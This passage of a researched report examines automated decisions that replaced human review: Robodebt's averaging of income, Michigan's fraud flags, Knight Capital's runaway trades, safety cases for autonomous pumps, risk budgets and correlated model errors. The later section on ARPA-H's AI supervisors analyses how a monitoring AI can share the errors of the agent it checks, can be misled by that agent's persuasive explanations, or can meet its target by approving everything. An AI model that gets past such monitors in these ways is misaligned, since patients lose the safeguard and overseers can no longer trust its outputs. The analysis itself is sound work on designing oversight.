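People whom the system had already accused waited longer. The governor's office said state law barred it from reopening cases more than a year old, but Levin said the Department of Labor had told him otherwise, according to Michigan Public (2016). Some lawyers also doubted the state's claim that a person was reviewing every new flag. The 93% figure became public in December 2016, more than three years after the launch, and the agency reassigned Moffet-Massey in January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

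The agency had little financial reason to look for mistakes. SBAM, a business association, reports that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. An agency that wrongly accuses people gains money, as an insurer does when it wrongly refuses claims, and the higher penalty income looks like success in catching fraud.

After the final review, the agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state later agreed to a separate $20 million settlement. In the federal case, an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors in 2023 because the claimants hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

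### How Robodebt created debts by averaging

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, according to the later public inquiry, as quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

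Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, usually a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software divided the person's annual wages equally among the 26 fortnights of the tax year and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported. If they didn't prove it, the department demanded repayment.

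Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and receives benefits for the second half. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (the real rules were more complicated).

| Second half of the year | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
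| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Correct benefit over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$1,950 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The person reported everything correctly and received the right amount, but now appears to owe A$5,850. The tax record is also correct. The debt comes from wrongly assuming that the person earned the money evenly through the year.

Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, but people who claim benefits for part of a year are among the least likely to have one. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge wrote that this should have been obvious to senior officials, since many recipients had casual, part-time or intermittent work. An expert witness to the inquiry made a similar point in The Conversation about students, whose earnings often fall unevenly across a tax year because the academic year and the tax year don't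 coincide.

### What the compliance officers used to do

Before Robodebt, the department already matched its records against tax data, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. According to extracts from the inquiry's report in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compliance officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen for their large discrepancies. An officer could look in the file for an explanation and ask the recipient or the employer when the work was done. Officers sometimes averaged income, but LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, quotes the inquiry's finding that they did so "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and with other information to support the result.

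Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows that under Robodebt the department automated averaging, stopped having compliance officers review the cases, and pursued far more people than before. It planned to apply the measure to more than 850,000 possible overpayments, which officers would have needed over 42 years to review at the old rate.

Some of the checks that disappeared were probably never part of a written procedure. An officer who saw that a job had ended in December would know not to spread the wages through to June. An officer might also notice that one employer appeared under two names, or that the post office had returned a letter unopened. A designer who automates only the written steps will leave such checks out, perhaps without anyone noticing.

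The cost of an officer's time also protected people by discouraging the department from pursuing unlikely debts. Suppose a review costs A$200 and a genuine debt averages A$2,000. The department gains from a review only if the chance of a genuine debt is above 10%. If an automatic letter costs A$1, the department gains whenever the chance is above 0.05%. The work of disproving a false debt then shifts from the officer to the recipient, who isn't paid for it.

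That work could be very hard because the scheme looked back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might need payslips from a casual job five years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people couldn't respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department had markers in its records meant to exempt vulnerable people or get them more help, but it applied them inconsistently and they often lapsed.

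Asking recipients for evidence is reasonable, because they may know things that the department doesn't, but it was unfair for the department to default to its own guess when nobody had evidence of fortnightly earnings. It collected the money based on that guess, sometimes by taking it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

### Why officials who knew of the problem didn't stop it

Government lawyers had pointed out Robodebt's central flaw before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation.

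By early March the Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income wouldn't change. Cabinet's spending committee approved it on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

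By the end of 2016, critics were publicly calling the scheme inaccurate and possibly illegal. The department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, investigated. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it resumed. The anti-corruption commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. An outside review is a weak safeguard if it relies on the agency under review to supply the important documents.

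The commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It decided not to refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

Recipients also won many cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. But each ruling applied to one person, and the department kept sending letters to everyone else. The inquiry found that Alan Tudge, then the minister responsible for the Department of Human Services, had used the media in a way that discouraged criticism. The scheme ended in November 2019, soon after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. By then it had run for more than four years, and nearly five had passed since the first legal advice.

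### What Robodebt cost

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,100. The calculation was unlawful in every case, but some of these people did owe money. The court settlement has a category for those whose recalculated debts equalled or exceeded what the government had collected.

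A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. Some people went without food or died by suicide after receiving these debts.

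The government refunded the money and paid about A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. Documents that came out during the inquiry led to a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Eligible people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but individually assessed payments won't start until mid-2028.

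About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the scheme to save A$1.7 billion.

### What carries over to AI

Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, but the rule they gave it was wrong. It would have passed a test that only checked whether it followed its specification. An AI system could learn a similar fault from an agency's records. If the agency records a debt whenever someone fails to reply, a model trained on those records will partly learn to predict who doesn't answer letters, and it would still score well on a test that used the same records. To find the problem, the agency would need a sample of cases in which staff had established the recipient's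 real earnings from payslips or employers.

An advantage of fixed rules is that people can read them. Government lawyers could object to averaging before the scheme existed because a short description was enough to show the flaw. A machine-learning model may have no such description, so an agency would rely more on testing it against cases with known answers.

AI might also restore some of the checking these agencies lost when they removed caseworkers. An agency could use a language model to read payslips, ask people when a job ended and check whether the dates explain a discrepancy. That would help people who reply, but not someone like Broe, who never saw the agency's messages. To protect people like him, an agency would have to stop treating a failure to reply as an admission, whatever software it used.

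The royal commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions across government (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Such a body should be able to sample cases at random and contact the people in them directly, so that it doesn't depend on the agency for information as the Ombudsman did.

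## What must replace the human: the cases compared

Robodebt automated the calculations that compliance officers did, but it didn't replace the questions they asked employers. The officers' slow pace had also limited how many people a bad rule could hurt, and Robodebt removed that limit without replacing it. Each function that a person served needs its own tested substitute.

### The cases side by side

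The tables compare eight cases. The insulin program is UpDoc, and the language-model row describes the trial in Nairobi's clinics.

| Decision | Who makes the final decision | Can an error be undone? | Does anyone observe the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose | Software, under a clinician's rule | Only within hours | Yes, in the next glucose readings |
| Treatment with language-model advice | Clinician | Depends on the illness | In the trial, after 14 days |
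| Breast screening (MASAI) | Radiologist | Sometimes, at the next screening | Yes, after two years or more |
| Diabetic eye screening | Software | Usually, at next year's test | For patients who see a specialist, but few others |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | Doctor so far, software later | Within days for most drugs | Only if someone reports harm |
| Consumer loan | Software or an underwriter | A refused applicant can try elsewhere | For approved loans only |
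| Insurance denial | Doctor, at least on paper | The money, but not the missed care | Mostly when patients appeal |
| Benefit debt or fraud finding | Software | The money, years later | Mostly when people appeal |

| Decision | Evidence before wide use | Fallback | Monitoring | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose | Software and usability tests | Locks and sends the patient to a doctor | Adverse-event reports | Maker for the software, clinician for the rule |
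| Treatment with language-model advice | Mostly written cases | Clinician ignores the advice | Expert panel, during the trial | Clinician |
| Breast screening (MASAI) | Trial of about 106,000 women | Two radiologists read the scan | Count of interval cancers | Radiologists and the programme |
| Diabetic eye screening | Trial of 900 patients | Retest or refer | Few checks on negative results | Maker, by contract |
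| Prescription renewal in Utah | 500 consultations, none about renewals | Escalation to a doctor | Full review, then a 5–10% sample | Unclear |
| Consumer loan | Validation on past loans | Underwriter, at some lenders | Back-testing | Lender, for its own losses |
| Insurance denial | No published error rate | Appeal | Appeals and denial rates | Insurer, which disputes it in court |
| Benefit debt or fraud finding | A rule that officials had already questioned | The agency's own guess | Appeals and complaints | Government, after years of litigation |

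The amount of evidence for a system has little to do with how much the software decides. The largest trial tested breast screening in which a radiologist still read every scan, while the benefits agencies accused people without any human check. Medical research has long-established rules for testing new ways of treating patients, but a benefits agency could change how it accused people without any comparable test.

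The fallback column shows who bears the consequences when the software lacks an input it needs. If the eye test can't get a usable photograph, the burden falls on the clinic, which refers the patient. If a claimant in Michigan didn't answer a questionnaire, the software recorded fraud, which cost the claimant thousands of dollars and the agency nothing. A missing input should trigger a safe default, but the organisation that runs the system has little reason to choose one if an unsafe default harms somebody else.

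Financial incentives also affect which errors institutions look for. Lenders study defaults because they lose money on them. Insurers and benefit agencies gain money when they wrongly refuse claims or demand debts that people don't owe, and they leave most errors to be found on appeal.

### Seven jobs and their substitutes

| What the human did | Substitute | Known weakness | Case that shows it |
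|---|---|---|---|
| Caught errors | A lower error rate, shown in trials | The result depends on the reference standard | IDx-DR found 91% or 68% of cases under different grading criteria |
| Added missing facts | Links to records, questions to the person | People can't report what they don't know | A Utah patient with failing kidneys and no symptoms |
| Noticed unsuitable cases | Input checks and a narrow intended use | The rejected cases may be the sickest | German patients with severe eye disease, whose photographs failed most often |
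| Limited the speed and number of errors | Automatic caps, gradual release | A cap does nothing unless it can stop the system | Knight Capital |
| Noticed drift | Back-testing, sample audits | Some outcomes arrive late or never | Loan applicants whom the lender refused |
| Gave reasons | Specific notices, human review on request | The person has to receive and understand the notice | Michigan's questionnaires, which didn't make the suspicion of fraud clear |
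| Bore responsibility | Liability for the maker or operator, with insurance | Victims may be unable to prove what went wrong | Doctronic's original terms, which excluded malpractice claims |

One conversation can do several of these jobs. A loan officer who phones an applicant may learn that the applicant has a new job, spot another person's debt on the credit report, and explain what would change the decision. When a lender splits this work between a notice, a complaints desk and a validation team, each part may function and still miss a pattern. For example, complaints staff may hear that one credit bureau is mixing up people with similar names, while the validators, who see only approved loans, never learn of it. Someone needs to receive all this information and have the authority to stop the system.

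The substitute should also do the job well enough for the people affected, even if the human did it badly. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, so replacing them with software might not change any decisions. Patients would still need someone to check whether a mismatched code was a clerical error.

Some substitutes should do better than the people they replace. Software can check every photograph for blur as thoroughly at five in the afternoon as at nine in the morning, and a search of pharmacy records doesn't depend on a patient's memory. Checks that nobody wrote down, like some of those Robodebt removed, are harder to replace.

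### Limiting the damage: Knight Capital

A person who spends five minutes on each case can make fewer than 100 mistakes in a working day. Software has no such limit, and a trading error in 2012 shows how much this matters. That software followed fixed rules and wasn't AI, but the same could happen with any system that acts faster than people can follow.

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, a router, took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what happened on 1 August 2012, and the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the causes:

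1. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
2. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on.
3. The old function had originally stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades and didn't retest the function, so it no longer knew when to stop.

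When the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff were watching throughout. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees then saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router or shown on the monitoring screen. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost immediately.

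The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with direct access to a market to have controls that reject an order before it goes out if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to duplicate another order. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight had controls earlier in the process but not enough at the router, and the SEC found that Knight's 2012 certificate did not state that the controls complied with the rule.

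A limit can also be too loose to help. Knight's router would have lost just as much money with a limit of $10 billion. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page from the body that oversees American brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds, couldn't show why they had chosen them, or had no adequate procedure for returning thresholds to their old level after a temporary increase.

Medicine and public administration could use similar controls. In Utah's early results, Doctronic's system recommended renewal for 72% of requests. If it approved 90 of the next 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the system could pause until someone found the cause. A benefits agency could send its first 1,000 debt notices, investigate a sample thoroughly, and send no more until it had the results. Such caps give people time to discover a fault while it has affected hundreds of people instead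 of hundreds of thousands, though they don't make any single decision more accurate. A pause in renewals could also leave patients without their medicine, so someone has to be available to deal with the requests that pile up.

### How the safety case changes

Researchers at the University of York have studied the safety of intravenous medication at two levels of independence. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes an advisory system, developed at Imperial College London, that suggests doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure. Another York project considered infusion pumps in intensive care that would adjust the medication themselves. If a hospital let such a pump treat sepsis without a clinician approving each change, its safety case might change like this:

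| Claim | Evidence when a clinician decides | Evidence when the pump decides |
|---|---|---|
| The doses are suitable | Tests on past patients, comparison with experts | A prospective trial on similar wards |
| Someone catches a wrong dose | Simulations with planted errors, under a normal workload | None, because the hospital can no longer make this claim |
| The readings are correct | The clinician can look at the patient and the sensor | Tests with loose sensors and blocked lines |
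| Difficult cases reach a person | The clinician sees every case | Measured escalation rates and response times |
| The patient survives a failure | The clinician sets the dose by hand | Tests of the pump's safe mode, and drills with staff |

In the advisory version, the clinician is a risk control, and the hospital should have evidence that the control works. It needs to know what share of wrong doses clinicians catch at three in the morning with several other patients to look after. A job description that requires clinicians to review each dose doesn't show how many errors they catch.

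That evidence also goes out of date. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged oversight of automated systems weakens the skills it requires. People stop paying attention when they approve one request after another, and they get worse at judging a task they no longer do themselves. Much of the paper's evidence comes from software developers and office work, so it may not fully apply to hospitals, where staff still treat patients directly. But the possible loss of skill is a good reason to repeat the tests with planted errors every few months instead of relying on results from the first week.

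The same problem affects the autonomous version when the pump alerts a nurse to take over. A nurse who adjusts these drugs only twice a year may not be well prepared to do so, unlike one who adjusts them every hour. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate staff and preserve their skills. For the pump, that could mean regular shifts in which nurses set the doses.

The evidence about doses must also improve. Hospital records show what happened after the dose a doctor chose, but not what would have happened after the dose the software recommended. Lenders similarly don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. A developer can estimate the missing outcomes with statistics, but only a prospective study can show that patients do well when the pump sets the dose.

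Shutting down a pump safely is also harder than it was for Knight, which could have stopped trading with little further harm. If a pump suddenly stopped giving a vasopressor, the patient's blood pressure could collapse. Continuing at the last dose rate for a few minutes is usually safer, unless that rate was the mistake. The safety case therefore needs separate plans for a lost sensor, a software crash and a wrong calculation.

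#### Why accuracy isn't a safety case

AMLAS, York's method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case, begins with what could go wrong in the whole system. The developer turns each hazard into a requirement for the software, then chooses data and trains, tests and deploys the model with that requirement in mind. For the pump, one hazard is that a blocked line makes blood pressure look low, and the pump responds by raising the dose. The software might be required to recognise such a reading within 20 seconds and hold the dose. The training and test data would have to include readings from blocked lines.

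Laher, Brackstone and colleagues went through this method with two makers of medical AI in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022). Both makers had judged the safety of their models mostly by performance measures, and neither had explicitly derived the model's requirements from hazards in the wider system. One said that overall safety involved more than the model's accuracy. Two companies are a tiny sample, but the habit is easy to understand because machine-learning engineers already measure accuracy. A pump could set an excellent dose 99.9% of the time and still be unacceptable if it responded to every blocked line by giving more of the drug.

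*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, extends the whole-system approach to AI of varying autonomy and places safety alongside privacy and equity. In the German eye study, for example, older patients were the most likely to get no result from the software. An average accuracy figure that left out patients without a result would hide a problem of both safety and equity.

### A risk budget

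A risk budget sets the total rate of serious errors that a service may allow and divides it among the parts of the system. Suppose an advisory AI makes a serious error in 1% of cases and human reviewers catch two-thirds of those errors. Serious errors then get through in about 0.33% of cases. Just to match this, an autonomous system would need an error rate of 0.33%, a third of the advisory AI's.

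By the rule of three from Utah's prescription pilot, a developer would need about 900 independent test cases without a serious error to be 95% confident of meeting that target. The number depends heavily on how good the reviewers were:

| Share of serious errors that reviewers catch | Serious errors that get through | Improvement the AI needs | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | None | 300 |
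| One-third | 0.67% | 1.5 times | 450 |
| Two-thirds | 0.33% | 3 times | 900 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10 times | 3,000 |

An organisation that has never measured how well its reviewers perform doesn't know which row it is in. The measurement should come from someone independent of both the companies that want to remove reviewers and the professional bodies defending their members' jobs, because the companies benefit if people assume reviewers perform poorly and the professional bodies benefit if people assume they perform well.

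The table also leaves out serious errors that reviewers introduce. If reviewers turned 0.2% of the AI's correct outputs into serious errors, the advised error rate would be about 0.53%, and the autonomous system would need only about 570 error-free cases to show that it matches that rate.

To be likely to pass the test, a system must be much better than the target requires. A system with a true error rate of 0.1%, well within the budget, would have only a 41% chance of getting through 900 cases without an error. Allowing one error would raise the chance of passing to 58%, but the test would then need about 1,425 cases. The developer should choose between these designs before seeing any results, because otherwise it could keep adding cases until the results looked good.

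A doctor who reviews only some of the cases can help the AI meet the error budget. Suppose the AI still makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 cases, but the system uses input checks and low confidence to select 1,500 cases for a doctor, and these contain 80 of the errors. The other 20 take effect without review. If the doctor catches two-thirds of the 80, about 27 get through, for a total of 47, which is over the budget of 33. The doctor would have to catch 85% to bring the total down to 32. That might be possible, since a doctor who reviews 15% of the cases could spend more than six times as long on each as one who reviews them all. But a semi-autonomous system still depends on a human catch rate, which the developer has to measure on the difficult cases that the system will escalate.

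### Errors shared across many sites

An error budget of 0.33% allows 33 errors in 10,000 cases, whether they are scattered or share one cause. When hundreds of doctors make the decisions, their mistakes partly cancel out because one doctor is too cautious, another misreads a certain kind of scan, and a third gets both right. If every hospital uses the same model, a patient it misjudges will probably get the same wrong answer at another hospital.

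Suppose 100 hospitals each use the model for 1,000 patients a year, and it makes 330 serious errors among those 100,000 patients. All the errors affect the 500 patients who have one rare combination of illnesses. The overall error rate is 0.33%, but for this group it is 66%. Each hospital sees about five such patients a year, and the model gets three or four of them wrong, which could easily look like bad luck. If the hospitals pooled their records, the pattern would be obvious.

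Testing can miss it as well. If the rare combination occurred mostly in ten hospitals that serve a particular community, a developer could test the system on 900 patients at one of the other 90 hospitals and find no errors. Testing it on 9,000 patients there might not help either. The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the people the system will serve, so testing 90 cases at each of ten varied hospitals is usually more informative than testing 900 at one.

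Buying different models helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against a third of the time by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

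The researchers also simulated employers that each ranked applicants with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and good human recruiters would also agree on rejecting them. But a borrower wrongly refused by one lender depends on the next lender's model not making the same mistake.

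Language models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o, so the figure may be different for newer models. It could be even higher if stronger models continue to make more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

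### AI supervisors

If people can't review every decision, another AI might be able to. The most ambitious attempt at this in medicine is ADVOCATE, a programme of the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). It is funding an AI agent that would manage heart failure between appointments, including changing prescriptions by itself, and a second AI to supervise it. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) states that the aim is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve outputs before anyone acts on them.

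The supervisor would read what the patient says and what the heart agent proposes. It would assess how urgent the case is, whether the proposal is accurate and how much harm acting or not acting could cause. It would then allow the action or refer it to a clinician. If the heart agent's reasoning got worse, the supervisor could stop it and put it into a safe mode. Haider Warraich, the programme's manager, told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisor would be harder to develop than the heart agent (*The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*).

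ARPA-H has chosen Stanford University to build the supervisor and three companies, including UpDoc, to build competing AI agents for heart care. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results. After two years of development, health systems will randomly assign patients to the AI or to usual care. This trial will provide much stronger evidence than Utah collected before its prescription pilot. But if every patient in the AI group has both the agent and the supervisor, the trial will measure their combined effect, not how much the supervisor contributes.

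The targets also need to be defined carefully. By the end of the second year, the heart agent should make serious errors in less than 3% of cases, and the supervisor should be more than 95% able "to ascertain accuracy" of the agent. If that means the share of outputs it judges correctly, a supervisor could pass by approving everything, since more than 97% of the outputs would have no serious error. It would be better to set separate targets for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. With 10,000 outputs and 300 serious errors, a supervisor that caught 95% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the other outputs would miss 15 errors and send 770 cases to clinicians, including 285 real errors and 485 false alarms. Clinicians could probably review that many, but because most would be false alarms, they might start approving flagged outputs without checking them.

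#### Whether the supervisor has the same faults

The main objection to AI supervisors is that they may be wrong about the same cases as the AI they supervise. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the damage. Let p₁ be the share of false claims that one model accepts, p₂ the share that another accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is:

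p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose there are 1,000 false claims that a dose is safe. The heart agent would accept 10% of them and the supervisor 5%.

| Correlation between errors | Unsafe doses that both accept | Share of the supervisor's 50 errors that the agent shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 10% |
| 0.26 | 22 | 44% |
| 0.36 | 29 | 57% |
| Highest possible | 50 | 100% |

Gorbett and colleagues used signals from inside 15 open-weight models and measured correlations of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. In the example, choosing a supervisor from another family would reduce the shared errors from 29 to 22, still more than four times the number expected if their errors were independent. The benefit was smaller in Gorbett and colleagues' own data, where models from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims,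 compared with 9.8% for models from the same family. With another way of reading the signals, mixing families made the result slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

These experiments used simple true-or-false claims. A supervisor that can look up a patient's records and check a calculation may do better, or it may do worse because a persuasive explanation from the first AI could mislead it.

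ARPA-H anticipated the objection and wants developers to build and train the supervisor independently of the heart agent. But both AIs will learn from the same health systems' records. The programme also excludes foundation models built from scratch, so both AIs could start from the same commercial model, or from two that learned from much of the same text. If a hospital's records systematically omit drugs that patients buy without a prescription, both AIs will overlook them.

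Simple checks that fail in different ways could help. Stanford's supervisor will filter out unusual cases, then apply fixed rules, then use an AI auditor that researches each claim and explains its verdict. A rule that blocks a dose above a set maximum doesn't depend on the language model's judgement. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a supervisory layer for clinical AI built on such rules, though so far only as a proof of concept on stored records. Fixed rules catch only the dangers somebody thought of, and Robodebt shows how much harm a confidently applied wrong rule can do, so a supervisor needs both fixed rules and an AI auditor.

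An operator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models about pairs of opposite statements. If both agree that a dose is above the limit and also that it is within the limit, both have made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 pairs in which both models accept ten false statements. In six of those pairs they also accept the true statement, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four they reject the true statement, and an operator who doesn't know the right answers can't distinguish these errors from correct answers.

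Doctors who see an AI's answer first also tend to repeat its mistakes, and they get tired, so the gap between human reviewers and an AI supervisor is smaller than the objection suggests. An AI supervisor could read all 10,000 outputs in full, which no clinic could pay a doctor to do. It would be a sensible extra check as long as someone measures how many planted errors it catches, including mistakes the underlying model is known to make, and people still audit a sample of the outputs both AIs approved.

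### Liability when no professional decided

Removing the professional also removes the person an injured patient would normally blame. A patient can be hurt by a decision that no person made, even if the engineer followed every procedure and the hospital used the product as instructed. The University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?* describes a 2018 meeting between specialists in several fields. Zoe Porter, an ethicist who studies these "responsibility gaps" in autonomous systems, was surprised to learn that lawyers and safety engineers had found the same gaps.

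The European Union's new Product Liability Directive fills part of this gap. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

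Under other provisions, the maker remains liable for defects that arise from its own updates or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety, so it is partly responsible for drift. It also can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a doctor should have caught the error, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor. This weakens the incentive to keep a doctor in the process mainly to take the blame.

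A mistake doesn't prove a defect, however. Legally, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. An eye test with a disclosed miss rate of 13% will miss some patients even when it works as described, and those patients may have no claim. The maker of IDx-DR went further than the law requires by accepting liability in its contracts for the device's performance. A compensation fund that paid anyone seriously harmed by an autonomous decision, whether or not the product was defective, would cover more people.

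Liability also encourages a maker to reduce errors only if injured people make claims. With 33 serious errors in 10,000 cases and average compensation of €100,000, a maker that paid for every error would owe an average of €330 per case. Cutting the errors to 10 in 10,000 would save it €230 per case. If only one injured person in ten claimed successfully, the saving would fall to €23, which might not pay for the improvement. Patients therefore need to know that an AI made the decision, and the operator has to keep records that show what it did.

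The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by a faulty pump could claim under it, but a loan applicant refused by a faulty model could not. The applicant has to rely on data protection, consumer and discrimination law, under which it is easier to get an explanation or a new decision than compensation from the lender.
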